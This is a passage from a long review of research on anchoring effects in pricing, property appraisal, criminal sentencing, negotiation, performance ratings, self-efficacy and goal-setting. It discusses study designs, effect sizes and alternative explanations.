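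Customers at a doughnut stand on the Berkeley campus paid an average of $0.44 when a sign read "$0.25 or Pay What You Want" and $1.04 when the suggested price was $1.75, compared with $0.66 when there was no suggested price. This effect (d = 1.08) was as large as those in many laboratory studies. But many other anchors had little or no effect. When an online shop started its price slider at $8, $20 or $50, customers paid an average of $8.88, $9.89 and $9.88. In another promotion, customers paid almost the same amount whether the slider started at $12 or $15.

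Jung and colleagues attribute this pattern to where the anchors fall in the distribution of customers' payments. About 99% of customers paid less than $20 for the media bundle, so anchors of $20 and $50 were both extreme, and the $30 gap had no effect. Across the payment experiments, pairs of anchors less than 50 percentile points apart never produced a significant effect, while six of the seven wider gaps did. Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchors were 70 percentile points apart, and Jung and colleagues suspect that researchers' habit of choosing such wide gaps has made anchoring look easier to produce than it is.

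Low anchors also had a larger effect than high ones. At the Cartoon Art Museum in San Francisco, visitors paid an average of $3.24 with no suggested amount and $2.47 when staff offered them the choice of paying a penny or whatever they wanted. Suggesting $5 raised the average to only $3.47, which was not a significant increase. Jung and colleagues think a low figure lets people pay little without feeling stingy. If so, part of the effect comes from what people infer from the figure about acceptable behaviour, and it may not carry over to shops with fixed prices.

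Several methods that should strengthen an anchor did not raise payments. Customers paid about $11 whether they learned that the previous customer had paid $8 or $12. Precise starting prices such as $19.99 worked no better than $20. When the researchers repeated some of the designs with online participants who only imagined paying, they easily found anchoring again. For example, a slider that started at $28.88 instead of $14 raised imagined payments from $13.01 to $15.78. In the real shop, the same change had no effect on the first day and raised payments by a non-significant 58 cents during the rest of the promotion.

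### What a seller could expect

Sellers have little reason to expect an incidental number, such as one in a restaurant's name, to affect what customers will pay, because studies reporting such effects have failed to replicate. A price attached to the product is more likely to have an effect, especially if customers have no clear idea of what the product usually costs. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (2023), people valued their personal data 52.6% less when they saw a low price range than when they saw a high one. Their answers bunched at the ends of the ranges, so the limits may account for part of the difference.

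An anchor that raises the average payment can still reduce revenue, because it also affects whether people buy. At the doughnut stand, 382 of 14,631 passers-by bought when the suggested price was $0.25, but only 87 of 14,548 did when it was $1.75. With the average payments above, the low sign brought in about $11.50 per thousand passers-by, the high sign $6.20 and the sign without a suggested price $10.60. If each doughnut cost between about 8 and 44 cents to supply, the sign without a suggested price would have been the most profitable, even though it produced neither the most customers nor the highest payments.

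The best anchor therefore depends on what the seller wants. Minah Jung said a low suggestion may suit a charity that wants many new donors (Stiffman, 2016, *Suggesting Low Gift Amounts Can Drag Down Fundraising Results, Study Finds*). Her co-author Leif Nelson advised charities that are unsure what counts as low to suggest nothing. Other studies of suggested prices under "pay what you want" have found higher payments, lower payments or no change, according to *The influence of external reference price strategies in a nonprofit arts organization's "pay-what-you-want" setting*.

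Most shops set a fixed price, where an anchor can help only by persuading more customers to pay it. The "pay what you want" experiments did not measure this. A shop could test it by showing a higher comparison price to randomly chosen customers and recording both sales and revenue. Counting sales matters because the high anchor at the doughnut stand would have looked like a success if the researchers had recorded only what each buyer paid.

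## Property appraisal, court sentences, negotiation and staff ratings

Estate agents, judges and managers have training, detailed information and a duty to get their numbers right, so anchors might influence them less than they influence a customer making a quick, low-stakes choice at a doughnut stand. But many of the numbers these professionals see at work are informative. A seller's asking price reflects what the seller knows about the house, and a prosecutor's demand reflects a trained reading of the evidence. Moving toward such a number is an error only if people give it more weight than it deserves.

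### Listing prices

The best-known test with professionals is Northcraft and Neale's 1987 experiment in Tucson, Arizona, which Plous (1993) describes in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a textbook chapter. Dozens of estate agents each toured one of two houses for sale, appraised at $74,900 and $135,000. They had 20 minutes to look around and a 10-page packet of the information they would normally use, including details of the house, other houses for sale nearby and recent local sales. For each house, the packets differed only in its listing price, which was 4% or about 12% above or below the appraised value. The table shows the agents' average estimates for the more expensive house, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

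| Listing price in the packet | Appraised value | Recommended selling price | Reasonable price to pay | Lowest offer to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $119,900 | $114,200 | $117,700 | $111,500 | $111,100 |
| $129,900 | $126,800 | $127,800 | $123,200 | $122,300 |
| $139,900 | $125,000 | $128,500 | $124,700 | $121,900 |
| $149,900 | $128,800 | $131,000 | $127,300 | $123,800 |

The highest and lowest listing prices were $30,000 apart, and the average appraisals at those prices were about $14,600 apart, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.49. Raising the listing price from $119,900 to $129,900 raised the average appraisal by about $12,600, but the next $20,000 added only about $2,000. The groups were small, so this pattern may be partly due to chance. The pattern would also make sense if agents treat listing prices as evidence. Sellers often ask too much but rarely too little, so an unusually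 low price suggests a problem with the house.

When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only about one in ten mentioned the listing price. Plous thinks some may have been reluctant to admit using it, but that many were probably unaware of its influence. The students in Northcraft and Neale's experiment also followed the listing price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, a later experiment with both students and agents, found an anchoring index of 0.67 for the agents.

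These experiments show that agents rely on listing prices more than they say, but not that they are wrong to do so. Northcraft and Neale had made up the listing prices, but the agents had no reason to suspect this. Even the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect*, written by the researchers who proposed selective accessibility, accepts that people's inferences about what a relevant number means may well explain results like these. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer's used-car experiment is a better test of an uninformative price. As Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) note in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, the price came from someone who admitted to being uninformed, and it still changed estimates of the car's value.

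A listing price that sways an agent's appraisal may have little influence on what a buyer finally pays, since buyers can compare houses and walk away. Bucchianeri and Minson analysed more than 14,000 house sales, allowing for differences in the properties, their location and the timing. Higher starting prices went with higher selling prices, as anchoring predicts, but overpricing the average home by 10% to 20% was associated with a selling price only $117 to $163 higher. The study was observational, so even this small effect may have other causes.

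### Sentencing demands

Judges often have to choose a number within wide legal limits. In German trials, the prosecution and the defence usually each demand a particular sentence before the judge decides. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that experienced judges who read identical case files gave sentences ranging from acquittal to 15 months in prison in a shoplifting case, and from acquittal to five and a half years in a rape case. Such wide disagreement leaves plenty of room for an outside number to influence the sentence.

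Englich and Mussweiler (2001) gave judges a realistic file on a rape case and varied the sentence the prosecutor demanded. The 19 participants in the first study were young trial judges with about nine months' experience on average, according to InThinking, a teaching website. In the third study, the judges averaged more than 15 years' experience and were told that a computer science student was playing the prosecutor. Those who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered one of 12 months. The demands were 22 months apart, so the anchoring index was about 0.36.

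That third study had only 16 participants. In their 2021 meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for the study's effect that includes zero. The judges might also have thought that a student who had read the file could have a sensible opinion about it.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, tested whether a prosecutor's demand affects sentencing even when judges know it is random. In one experiment, 39 practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and the experimenters told participants that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants said whether the demand was too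 low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence as if they were the judge. According to The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, a summary for general readers, the average sentences were about 4 months after the low demand and 6 months after the high one.

In the next experiment, 52 junior lawyers threw dice to determine the demand and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the demand was again three or nine months. Although 79% of the lawyers said that this number was irrelevant to their decision, the average sentence was about 5 months after the low throw and 8 months after the high one. This is the strongest evidence that an arbitrary number can influence a trained professional's judgement in a realistic case, because a dice throw carries no information about the shoplifter.

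The participants had to judge the demand before passing sentence, which made the number harder to ignore than it would be in a courtroom. In another of Englich's experiments, a spectator shouted either "Give him five years!" or "Set him free!" The meta-analysis lists two effects from this work, d = 0.92 with 90 people and d = 0.16 with 84. The smaller effect presumably comes from participants who did not have to assess the spectator's suggestion, since Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) report in *Combined Anchoring* that the effect can disappear without that step.

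### The legal meta-analysis

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies with 8,549 participants. They separated comparisons of an anchored group with a control group (56 effects) from comparisons of a high anchor with a low one (37 effects). The second kind should give larger effects, because it combines the upward pull of the high anchor with the downward pull of the low one. The table shows the average effects as d.

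| Studies included | Anchor against control group | High against low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals and law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant or inadmissible numbers | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Numbers put forward by one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Numbers that are informative or that the law requires people to consider | 0.59 | 0.65 |

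The average effect of high versus low anchors is close to the 0.825 that Schley and Weingarten found for anchoring in general, so legal settings do not seem to reduce anchoring. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both sets of studies, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Compared with a control group, irrelevant numbers had almost as large an average effect as informative ones, which suggests that people don't anchor only because a number is informative. The comparison is rough, because studies with irrelevant numbers also used different cases and different participants. The 0.65 in the last row rests on only two effects. One experiment that varied relevance directly, by Glöckner and Englich (2015), suggests that it does matter. According to the meta-analysis, the effect of a high rather than a low demand was 1.49 when the demand was relevant and 0.74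 when it was not, with 44 people in each comparison.

The three experiments in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, including the dice experiment, probably overstate the effect of anchors. Each had between 39 and 52 participants. If the true effect of a high rather than a low anchor is 0.62, the average after correction for publication bias, each experiment had roughly an even chance of reaching statistical significance. All three would reach it only about one time in seven, yet all three did, by narrow margins.

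About three-quarters of the participants in the meta-analysis were laypeople, many of them students or online workers. The professionals also mostly sentenced fictional defendants, and many read only a short description of the case. Compared with a control group, anchors had somewhat smaller effects when the written materials were richer (0.43) than when they were short (0.55), but larger effects when the materials were audio or video recordings (1.10). None of these differences was clearly reliable, and they do not show whether anchoring would be weaker in a real trial, where the judge hears days of evidence and a person's freedom depends on the result.

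Records of real trials cannot settle whether prosecutors' demands influence judges' sentences. Sentences closely follow the demands, but prosecutors ask for longer sentences for worse crimes, and judges deciding independently would also give longer sentences for those crimes.

### Both sides make demands

Most sentencing experiments gave participants a single demand, but real judges hear one from the prosecution and one from the defence. Englich and her colleagues found that defence lawyers also move their own recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. Since the prosecution speaks first in Germany, Englich suggested that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

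Imhoff and Nickolaus ran a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students to test whether the order of the sentencing demands matters. The students read a detailed manslaughter file with police, medical and witness reports, then both sides' closing arguments. The researchers varied the two demands and their order, and did not ask the students to assess either demand before choosing a sentence. Figures in the table are in months.

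| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands made no detectable difference, but both demands affected the sentence. Each extra month in the prosecution's demand added about 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month in the defence's added about 0.37. A defence lawyer can therefore offset a high prosecution demand with a low one. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that this may be a reason to name a low figure instead of asking for an acquittal, since asking for an acquittal gives the judge no number to move toward.

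The average sentences were close to the midpoint of the two demands, but individual students did not simply choose the midpoint. Their sentences were more scattered when the demands were 126 months apart than when they were 30 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus conclude that some students moved toward the prosecution's figure and others toward the defence's. Alternatively, a wide gap between the two lawyers' demands may make a case look unclear, so that students feel freer to follow their own views.

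The experiment is larger and more realistic than the earlier ones, but it cannot show that anyone made a mistake. Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that the students may have reasonably treated the demands as the opinions of two legal experts. A judge who did this would also choose a sentence between the two demands.

### Damages and remedies

In civil cases, judges and jurors must decide how much money to award for pain, which has no market price. In an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein (1996), mock jurors read about an injury, and the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $20,000, $5 million, $1 billion or no particular sum. Awards rose with the size of the request, even at a billion dollars. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, a larger request did not change how severe participants thought the harm was. But Englich reports that larger requests also raised the judged probability that the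 defendant had caused the injury, which suggests that a request can change people's view of the case as well as the sum they think is fitting.

Rachlinski and colleagues tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries with hypothetical cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, although a cap is not evidence of how badly a particular plaintiff suffered. In the meta-analysis, this effect was d = 0.46 for 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 for 58 American ones. A cap meant to limit awards may therefore raise some of them. The judges were also influenced by a plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show, and they gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. The last result involves no anchor, but it shows that a judge's sense of what an offender deserves is only loosely tied to a figure.

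Judges cannot avoid hearing numbers, so some proposed remedies aim to give them better ones. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie recommend well-designed sentencing guidelines and reasonable anchors. A guideline probably works partly by anchoring. If every judge starts from the same figure, sentences for similar crimes should become more alike, even if the figure is too high or too low. Hans, Helm and Reyna (2018), in *From Meaning to Money*, found that meaningful numbers helped mock jurors choose awards that matched their sense of a plaintiff's suffering. An anchor can therefore improve the judgement of people who have a view of the harm but struggle to express it in money.

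### First offers in negotiation

Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments on first offers. The side that made the first offer got a better deal, whether it was the buyer or the seller, and the size of the offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other negotiator focused on information that went against the offer, such as the opponent's alternatives or limit, or the negotiator's own target price. This resembles the "consider the opposite" strategy and fits the idea that an offer works by directing attention to facts that support it.

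Orr and Guthrie's meta-analysis of negotiation experiments found an average correlation of .50 between the anchor and the outcome, equivalent to a d of about 1.15. The effect was smaller when negotiators had other numbers available, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues found a correlation of .38 in comparable legal studies, but they warn against a strict comparison of the two figures because Orr and Guthrie used a method that probably produces larger effects.

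First offers and final prices can be correlated even if nobody's judgement is distorted. A seller who opens at €100 will hardly ever get €120, so a low opening limits the final price. If a seller asks for much more than the buyer expected, the buyer may also reasonably infer that the seller has a high minimum price or a good alternative. Anchoring experiments with random numbers rule out this inference, but real first offers always allow it, and it may be part of the reason negotiators who open high do well.

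Precise offers have a stronger anchoring effect than round ones. In experiments by Loschelder and colleagues, an offer of €121.63 had a stronger effect than €125, which had a stronger effect than €120. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) suggested that precise numbers make people think in smaller units, so they adjust less. For example, a buyer who adjusts in three steps might move from €120 to €90 in steps of €10, but from €121.63 to only €118.63 in steps of €1. A competing explanation is that people take a precise figure as a sign that whoever named it has done the calculations and knows what the thing is worth.

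Later experiments by Loschelder and colleagues, with 1,320 people, tested these explanations by comparing amateurs with experts in fields such as property, jewellery and cars. If precision works only through smaller steps, it should affect both groups in the same way. More precise opening offers had steadily stronger effects on amateurs. Moderate precision also helped with experts, but extreme precision backfired because they took it as a sign that the other side was incompetent. Giving experts a reason for the figure removed this disadvantage. The results favour the social explanation, at least for experts.

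This may also explain why precision made little or no difference in Schley and Weingarten's metastudy, and why a starting price of $19.99 worked no better than $20 in the "pay what you want" experiments. In those tests, people saw a number in a question or on a website and had no negotiating partner whose competence they could judge.

### Ratings of other people's work

Managers have usually seen a number before they rate their staff, such as last year's rating or the score the employee has proposed. Thorsteinson and colleagues (2008) showed in experiments that judgements of performance move toward a score the rater has considered beforehand. Bellé, Cantarelli and Belardinelli (2017) also reported anchoring in performance ratings by public-sector managers and employees. Rating scales have fixed ends, but in the legal studies a fixed scale did not reliably weaken anchoring.

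Last year's rating, unlike a throw of the dice, is a relevant anchor, because people who worked well last year usually work well this year too. Suppose a manager's own observations suggest a score of 5 out of 10, and last year's score was 8. If the two are equally good evidence, the best estimate is 6.5, so a manager who gives 6.5 is not making a mistake. To show a bias, an experiment has to make the earlier score uninformative, for example by assigning it at random and telling the raters so. An experiment that replaces the true earlier score with a false one without telling the raters shows that they use the score, but not that they use it too much.

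Even when it is sensible for a manager to consider an employee's old rating, one mistake can affect many later ratings if every manager does so. Suppose an employee whose work deserves a 5 every year is mistakenly given an 8, and each new rating is the average of the previous rating and what the manager observes. The next three ratings will be 6.5, 5.75 and about 5.4, all too high because of the original mistake. An employer may take these scores for independent judgements and trust them too much. Managers can avoid this by writing down their own score before they look at the old one.

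## Judgements of one's own ability, and persistence

People's estimates of their own ability may affect what they do, unlike their guesses about the length of a river. Someone who expects to solve 4 puzzles out of 20 may give up sooner than someone who expects to solve 18. If an arbitrary number can change that expectation, it may also change how long the person keeps trying.

### Self-efficacy

Self-efficacy is a person's judgement of how well they can carry out a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea, distinguished it from the belief that an action will bring results. A student may be sure that daily practice leads to good marks but doubt that she can practise every day. Self-efficacy is also narrower than general confidence, since a person can feel capable at algebra and hopeless at public speaking.

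Bandura (1982), in *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, argued that people's judgements of their own ability influence what they choose to do, whether or not the judgements are accurate. In his theory, these judgements also determine how much effort people make and how long they continue when a task goes badly. People who doubt their ability see little point in going on after a setback, while confident people try harder.

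Critics suspected that self-efficacy predicts behaviour without causing it, because people who expect to do well are often right about their own skill. Bandura (1984) replied in *Recycling Misconceptions of Perceived Self-Efficacy* that such beliefs contribute to performance. Much of the early evidence came from treatments for phobias. In a 1977 study of adults who were afraid of snakes, self-efficacy judgements correctly predicted behaviour on 85% of later tasks. But some of these treatments may also have taught people new ways of coping, as DiStefano (1989) points out in *The Effects of Anchoring Biases on Teachers' Self-Efficacy and Performance*, a dissertation at the City University of New York. A fair test has to change the belief without changing the skill, which an arbitrary anchor should do.

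### The 1986 experiments

Cervone and Peake (1986) ran such a test with 62 undergraduates. Each student faced up to 20 anagrams and 20 cyclical graphs, which are line drawings to trace without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. Half were to start with the anagrams and the others with the graphs. They had 15 minutes in all, and the experimenter told them the puzzles would get harder.

Before they began, students in the two anchor groups watched the experimenter put what appeared to be 20 cards, numbered 1 to 20, into a cloth bag and shake it. Each student then drew a card. The cards were in fact identical, and all read 4 for one group and 18 for the other. Students copied the number into a questionnaire and answered the comparative question, which asked them to compare their own ability with it. The next question, which measured self-efficacy, asked how many of the puzzles they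 could solve. A third group answered this question without drawing a card.

The students then worked in 15-second trials. After an unsuccessful trial, they could try the same puzzle again, go on to the next one, or switch to the other kind of puzzle. They did not know that only the first eight puzzles had solutions. The session ended when a student switched, so persistence meant staying with the first kind of puzzle.

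Students who had drawn 18 expected to solve the most puzzles, and those who had drawn 4 expected to solve the fewest. Persistence followed the same order, and the high-anchor group stayed with the first task longer than the group without an anchor. Cervone and Peake found the same pattern in a second experiment with 23 high-school students, who all started with the graphs. The low number in that experiment was 2 instead of 4.

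The insoluble puzzles made this a clean test of willingness to continue. Everyone failed beyond the eighth puzzle, so more skilful students could not keep going simply because they were succeeding. For the same reason, the experiments cannot show whether confidence improves results. The students who persisted longest solved nothing extra, and as far as they knew they were using up time they could have spent on the other puzzles.

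### From the anchor to the belief to the behaviour

Because the experimenters assigned the numbers at random, they could show that the anchor changed both the estimates and the persistence. It is harder to establish that the anchor changed persistence by changing self-efficacy. Cervone and Peake tested this statistically and found that students with higher self-efficacy persisted longer when the anchor was held constant, and that the anchor no longer predicted persistence once self-efficacy was held constant.

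This result is what one would expect if the anchor affected persistence only through self-efficacy, but other explanations fit too. Suppose the high anchor raises estimates by 4 puzzles and persistence by 2 trials, and that among students who drew the same number, each extra puzzle in the estimate goes with half a trial more persistence. Then 4 × 0.5 = 2, and self-efficacy seems to account for the entire effect. But students were not randomly assigned their estimates within each group. Those who gave higher estimates may have enjoyed puzzles more, which would also make them persist longer. If an extra puzzle in the estimate really caused only a tenth of a trial more persistence, self-efficacy would explain 0.4 of the 2 trials, and the anchor must have produced the other 1.6 in some other way. The statistical test would give the same result whether the true effect of an extra puzzle was half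 a trial or a tenth.

An anchor could plausibly affect persistence without changing students' beliefs about their ability. A student who has just written "18" on a form may treat it as a target, and one who has told an experimenter to expect 12 solutions may be embarrassed to stop at 8. The samples were also small, with about 20 students per anchor condition in the first experiment and about 8 in the second, so a direct effect of the anchor could easily have gone undetected.

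A later procedure by the same researchers, called sequence anchoring, does not use a drawn number. Students rated their confidence of reaching each of five levels of performance, starting with either the lowest or the highest. Both groups answered the same questions, so they had the same information. Yet those who started low ended with lower self-efficacy than those who started high, and students who skipped the ratings came out in between. According to DiStefano, self-efficacy again controlled the outcome. This makes it less likely that the card itself served as a target, although starting with the highest level might also suggest a target.

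### Whether the belief lasts

An anchor's effect on self-efficacy can persist even after people get feedback on their performance. Cervone and Palmer (1990) used a number drawn from a bag to change people's self-efficacy for 30 geometric puzzles, then asked them to judge their ability again after the tenth and twentieth puzzles. The experimenters controlled the feedback so that everyone had the same record of success and failure, but the gap in self-efficacy between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups persisted.

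This fits older work on false feedback. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenter told them that they had done well or badly, then explained that this feedback was false. People told they had done well still estimated that they had identified more notes correctly than those told they had done badly. The kind of feedback Cervone and Palmer gave is also ambiguous, since someone who has solved half the puzzles so far can see this as a good start or a poor one. Repeating the same question may also have helped preserve the gap, because people tend to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

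### Later tests of persistence

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1986 experiments in a large preregistered study. The later tests changed the procedure, and their results are mixed.

The largest positive result comes from a Singapore study of 256 children working on mathematics problems, reported in *Effects of Anchoring on Perceived Self-efficacy, Task Persistence and Performance* (2007). The paper appears to be the published version of Ang (2002), *Anchoring, self-efficacy, task persistence and achievement*, a master's thesis on pupils in the last year of primary school. The experimenters gave two groups false information about how a hypothetical peer had done, which made the task seem very easy or very difficult. A third group received no information about a peer. The information changed both the children's self-efficacy and how long they persisted.

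This "anchor" gives relevant information, unlike a card drawn from a bag. A child who hears that others found a task easy is right to expect more success. In Bandura's theory, watching how other people do is one of the normal sources of self-efficacy. A 1978 study by Brown and Inouye found a strong effect of this kind without any anchor. Male college students who saw someone fail lost confidence and gave up quickly if they thought that person was about as able as they were, but kept working if they thought themselves better. The Singapore children may also have persisted because giving up on an "easy" task is embarrassing. The Singapore study therefore supports Bandura's theory better than it supports the claim that an arbitrary number can change behaviour.

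The false information changed the persistence of higher-ability pupils more than that of lower-ability pupils. The lower-ability pupils tended to see success and failure as outside their control, and someone who thinks this way has less reason to work longer when told a task is easy.

DiStefano's own experiment comes closest to an independent replication. She had 51 trainee teachers each teach a different preschool child to arrange objects by length. Some trainees read that the task was not difficult and that the average teacher could get a child to order eight objects in one session. Others read that it was quite difficult and that the average was four, and a third group read neither.

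On an 11-question measure of self-efficacy, the average scores were 57.8 out of 100 in the low group, 61.2 in the control group and 67.6 in the high group. DiStefano found no significant effect of the anchor, but the gap between the high and low groups corresponds to a d of about 0.6, which a study with 17 people per group will often fail to detect. On a single question about how sure participants were that they could teach the skill, the averages were 64.1, 71.8 and 80.0, and the difference was significant. DiStefano suggests that the anchor's influence may have worn off by the end of the long questionnaire, and that a single question, like the one in the 1986 experiments, was more sensitive to it.

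Self-efficacy on the long measure had almost no correlation with how many minutes the teachers persisted (r = .07), and the anchor had only a weak one (r = .19, not significant). With 51 people, the anchor's correlation is compatible with anything from no effect to a substantial one. Minutes were also a poor measure of the teachers' willingness to go on, because a lesson with a four-year-old ends when the child has had enough. Teachers who had read about eight objects did teach longer series (r = .35), which suggests that they took the number as a guide to what to attempt.

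The clearest evidence against an effect on behaviour comes from Switzer (1988), *Judgment Processes in Motivation*, a dissertation at the University of Illinois. Participants worked on a continuous decision task, and Switzer tested the effect of anchors with and without feedback, other relevant information and assigned goals. Both relevant and irrelevant information strongly anchored people's predictions of their own performance. But several measures of their behaviour, including behaviour toward things unrelated to the task, showed no matching change. Switzer and Sniezek published work under the same title in 1991, in which anchors also shifted people's estimates of how many sentences they could unscramble.

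The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A student facing an insoluble graph has little to go on except a belief about their own ability, so a small change in that belief may decide when they stop. In a task with regular feedback or a goal to meet, people have other reasons to work harder or ease off. The 1986 effect on persistence may also have been a fluke or an overestimate, since both are common in small experiments. The effect of anchors on people's predictions of their own performance is much better supported, since it appeared on at least one measure in all of these studies.

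### Judging what one has just done

Anchors affect people's predictions about themselves, which is unsurprising because such predictions are uncertain. In *What have I just done?*, anchors also moved people's estimates of what they had done a minute earlier. The table shows the average estimates from the paper's six experiments. The mazes row combines estimates from people who solved the mazes and partners who watched them.

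| What people estimated | True number | Anchors | After low anchor | No anchor | After high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams they had received | 20 | 10 and 30 | 17.8 | 19.9 | 22.5 |
| Maths problems solved correctly | 22 | 11 and 33 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 29.2 |
| Stairs climbed | 23 | 11 and 35 | 19.9 | 23.2 | 28.0 |
| Mazes completed | 18 | 9 and 27 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Maths problems, absurd anchors | 22 | −128 and 172 | 19.7 | not tested | 24.1 |
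| Stairs, absurd anchors | 23 | −31 and 77 | 25.3 | not tested | 34.5 |

The gaps between the estimates were about a quarter to three-fifths of the gaps between the ordinary anchors. These ratios are similar to those for general knowledge, even though the participants had only just left the stairs when the experimenter asked.

The evidence that absurd anchors have an effect is weaker than it looks. In the maths version, the researchers left out 66 of the 156 participants for making a mistake in the problems or failing an attention check, and the difference was no longer significant when they included everyone. In the stairs version, people asked whether they had climbed more or fewer than −31 stairs gave an average estimate of 25.3, slightly higher than the average in the earlier experiment for people who had seen no anchor. The effect came from the high anchor of 77 stairs, which was exaggerated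 but not absurd.

The maze experiment tested whether knowledge of one's own behaviour protects against anchoring. One student in each pair solved the mazes while the other watched, and anchors influenced both about equally. But this is a weak test, because the watcher saw every maze and had nothing else to do, and so may have known the number of mazes at least as well as the solver did.

### Using anchors to study what beliefs do

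Cervone and Peake used an anchor as a tool for changing a belief so that they could see what the belief does. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues turned this idea into a general method in 2025, the anchoring-based causal design. Suppose that people who think others give a lot to charity also give more themselves. The belief may be the cause, or both may come from being rich and living among generous neighbours. Researchers can separate these explanations if they have an instrumental variable, meaning something random that changes the belief and affects the behaviour in no other way. In this design the instrument is the anchor in a comparative question. The effect of the belief is then:

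effect of belief = (average outcome in high-anchor group − average outcome in low-anchor group) ÷ (average belief in high-anchor group − average belief in low-anchor group)

Researchers must assign the anchors at random, and the anchors must change the belief enough, because dividing by a tiny difference gives a very unreliable estimate. The anchor must also affect the outcome only through the belief. Researchers can argue for this last assumption, called the exclusion restriction, but cannot test it directly.

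In one experiment, people in Israel said whether the average household gives more or less than either 120 or 12,000 shekels a year to charity, estimated the average, and then said how much they would donate if they won 100,000 shekels. The researchers analysed base-10 logarithms of the amounts to keep a few enormous answers from dominating the averages. The typical estimate was about 5.5 times as large after the high anchor, and the typical intended gift was about 1.6 times as large. On the logarithmic scale these gaps are 0.74 and 0.21, a ratio of about 0.28, which means that someone who believes others give ten times as much would give about 1.9 times as much. In a second round with new participants, the last figure was about 1.6.

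The other experiment concerned the chance of a recession. Most people already thought a recession more than 40% likely, so anchors of 5% and 40% moved the average estimate by only 3.5 percentage points, too little for the method to work. Anchors of 10% and 80% moved it by 16 points. Each extra point in the perceived chance of a recession then added about 0.54 points to people's estimate of the chance that national unemployment would rise, and 0.23 points to their estimate of the chance that they would become unemployed themselves. Beliefs about a recession had no such effect when people described unemployment or their household's finances on verbal scales, with options such as "somewhat increase".

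Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues suggest that the mixed results may reflect differences between Israel in 2024 and the setting of the American study they were trying to replicate. But the pattern also raises doubts about the exclusion restriction, because the belief had the expected effect on answers in percentages, the unit of the anchor, but not on answers in words. Similarly, the charity anchors and the intended gifts were both in shekels. Someone who has just thought about 12,000 shekels may name a larger gift because of number priming or scale distortion, without changing their beliefs about what others give.

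The anchors did not change unrelated beliefs, but this is only partly reassuring, because a filler question separated the topics in those tests. The question about the intended gift came straight after the estimate of what others give.

The shifts in belief had faded but were still detectable at the follow-up, an average of 8.8 days later. The effect on the recession estimate had fallen from 16 points to 5, and the effect on the charity estimate by more than half. An anchor can therefore change a belief for long enough to influence a decision made soon afterwards, but probably not long enough to influence a habit.

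Cervone and Peake's experiments have the same structure, with a random number, a belief and an outcome, but they are a stronger test in one respect. Their outcome was how long students persisted with puzzles they could not solve, and a number cannot carry over to persistence as easily as it can to another answer in shekels. The remaining worry is that students treated the number as a target. A larger experiment could check this by having some students draw 4 or 18 and compare it with something other than their own ability, such as the number of puzzles in the pile. If those who drew 18 still persisted longer, the number would be affecting their behaviour without first changing what they thought they could do.

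## Self-set goals, work estimates and output

An anchor could also change how much people do by changing the goals they set. Suppose a student considers whether to write more or fewer than 1,000 words today, then sets a target of 600 instead of her usual 400. If she works until she reaches it, she writes 200 extra words because of the anchor, even though her view of her ability hasn't changed. The students who persisted longer in Cervone and Peake's experiments may have treated the number on their card as a target.

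The idea depends on a large body of research on goals. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that specific, difficult goals lead to better performance than easy goals or instructions to do one's best, as long as people are committed to the goal and able to reach it. Difficult goals make people try harder and keep going longer. With a specific goal, people also know when they have done enough, whereas someone only doing their best can decide that almost any result is good enough. According to IDEA's *Inspired students to set and achieve goals which really challenged them*, a guide for university teachers, both laboratory and field studies have consistently found that specific and challenging goals raise performance.

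Even if anchors affect goals and goals affect output, the effect of anchors on output could be small. Suppose people aim to list 10 ideas when they have seen no number, and an anchor of 30 moves their goal 30% of the way toward it, to 16. If each extra idea in the goal adds 0.2 ideas to their list, they will list 1.2 more ideas.

Suppose an anchor raises goals by d = 0.8, about the average effect in anchoring research, and a goal one standard deviation higher raises output by 0.3 standard deviations. The anchor's effect on output would then be d = 0.24, and researchers would need about 270 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Most experiments in this area have been much smaller.

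### Anchored goals

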